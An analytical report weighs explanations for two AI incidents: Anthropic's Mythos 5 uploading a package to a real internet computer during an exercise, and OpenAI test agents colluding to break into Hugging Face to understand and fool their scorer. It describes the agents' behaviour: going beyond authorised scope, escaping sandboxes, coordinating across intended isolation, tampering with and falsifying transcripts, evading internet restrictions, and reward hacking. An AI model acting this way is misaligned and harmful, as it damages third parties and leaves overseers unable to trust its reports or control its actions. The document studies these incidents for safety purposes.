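The three explanations predict different behaviour if the model had better evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic edited the log to add such evidence and reran the model from just before it committed to the upload. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs, the same as before.

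If a belief in the simulation had driven its behaviour, these doubts should have held it back. The result therefore favours indifference or knowledge. It doesn't rule out belief, because the model could write that a target might be real and still think this unlikely. When Anthropic combined this experiment with a similar one from slightly earlier in the run and asked about real-world effects, the model acknowledged them in only 17 per cent of runs with the added evidence and 10 per cent without it.

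A more explicit edit, which added a line stating that the model had reached a live computer on the public internet, had the opposite effect. The model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. If it had already known that the computer was real, or had not cared, it should have uploaded the package anyway.

A fourth explanation fits both results better. The model may treat any remaining doubt as permission to continue, and stop only when no doubt is left. The table gives invented likelihoods for the two results and assumes the results are independent given each explanation.

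| Explanation | Continues despite signs of reality | Stops when told plainly | Both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed it was in a simulation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Did not care | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Knew the systems were real | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Treated doubt as permission | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

With equal priors, the fourth explanation would have a probability of 69 per cent and belief 15 per cent. But the fourth was constructed to fit the results. If its prior were a fifth as large as each of the others, its probability would fall to 31 per cent, just below belief at 34 per cent.

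A higher prior could be justified because Anthropic had seen similar behaviour before. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business test after calling it unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for user credentials without permission. The two edits are less independent than two separate incidents would be, because both restarted the same run.

The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing may have contributed too. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model in 90 per cent of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. The reminder contained no information about whether the internet was real, so this effect is compatible with all four explanations.

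Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic considered the model's actions consistent with knowing that the internet was real, but found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

### How far the Mythos 5 result generalises

Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, because the model kept working on its exercise and never tried to hide what it had done. A model trying to escape oversight would have had more reason to hide its actions, so the incident gives little support to that form of misalignment.

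The recklessness extends beyond this one run. In simulated exercises with similar flaws, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 also tried to get past the boundaries of its test environment in about 60 per cent of runs on coding tasks outside cybersecurity. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the AI model running the tests was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Mythos 5 was also right when it called these environments simulated.

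Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four incidents of this severity, involving seven runs. Few of those transcripts involved both accidental internet access and an instruction to attack something, so dividing seven by 481 million would not give the rate at which models behave like this when they have the opportunity.

The four incidents do not all have the same explanation either. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but acted on the mistaken belief that the company had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model engaged with the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct order cut it to zero.

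Anthropic judged its own models in all these tests and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. Its September conclusion was less flattering than its first, which makes it somewhat more credible, though the company also cites the incidents to support its call to slow frontier development. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks.

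### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known security flaws. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret text called a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

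Early reports differed in how specific a motive they gave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) referred more generally to a search for information the agents needed to complete the test. The second description includes the first, so it is at least as probable.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) proposed a different specific motive. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer (the program that decides whether an agent has passed) rather than to steal answers.

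The best evidence for this is that the agents already knew how to calculate the flag for any of their tasks, having worked it out within hours of setting up their main message board. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. That method could not work for many agents, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited as the task requires.

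An agent in this position would gain little from a list of flags but a lot from learning how to fool the scorer. The attack is therefore more probable if METR's explanation is right than if the agents wanted the flags. It is weaker evidence against the theory that they were looking for worked solutions, because an agent with a solvable task could have used a worked solution either to pass honestly or to appear to have done so.

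The agents' chains of thought support the same conclusion, but less clearly. An AI model classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When required to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not check these labels carefully and considers the two motives hard to separate, because agents could have had other reasons for wanting the records.

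The reasons the 100 agents gave also amount to far fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and they read each other's messages, so a reason that one agent posted could spread to many others. The agents already had the flags, which is more independent evidence because it doesn't depend on the reasons they gave.

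Neither motive explains why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. In their reasoning, the agents often said they wanted to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, but METR did not investigate whether this was the cause.

### What the agents knew

A mistake is a less plausible explanation here than for Mythos 5. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised their actions as unintended, and found no case of an agent deciding that the attack was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Agents that recognised their actions as unintended and continued were misaligned in the sense used in model forensics, whatever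 they hoped to find.

At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but in the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the scorer. Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their behaviour therefore does not show that they were trying to escape human control, since agents that mainly wanted to do so would probably have tried to mislead people more often.

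For much of this evidence, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although the model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that it had lied. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and METR may have missed subtler cases.

METR could not rerun the main model to test its explanation because OpenAI had deactivated the model. A useful experiment would have been to tell the agents that the scorer checked only the flag. If they were attacking Hugging Face to learn how to fool a stricter scorer, most of them should then have stopped.

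### Other readings and the wider pattern

In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks, and that the attack was a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. OpenAI emphasises solutions more than METR does, but the two accounts are compatible, since the agents could have looked for solutions and information about the scorer in the same place.

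Agreement between the reports adds little independent support, because Greenblatt was one of METR's three investigators and OpenAI drew on their work for its own report. OpenAI also requested the investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI decided which dates the investigators would cover and could remove non-public information from their report.

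METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

Earlier incidents suggest that the interest in the scorer was part of a broader disposition. In May, an OpenAI agent could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to get round its internet restrictions. Another left a message asking other agents for a missing protein database file. Neither task was a cybersecurity test, and both agents were looking for missing material rather than information about a scorer. A tendency to use unauthorised means when a task is blocked would explain both these cases and the attack.

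Anthropic's experiments offer some support for a link with reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38 per cent of runs. This shows that such training can produce the behaviour in a Claude model, but doesn't establish that it caused the behaviour in OpenAI's model.

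METR did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour developed during training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Its investigation also excluded the days after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. If those later attacks had nothing to do with passing ExploitGym, the agents had other motives that METR's explanation does not cover.
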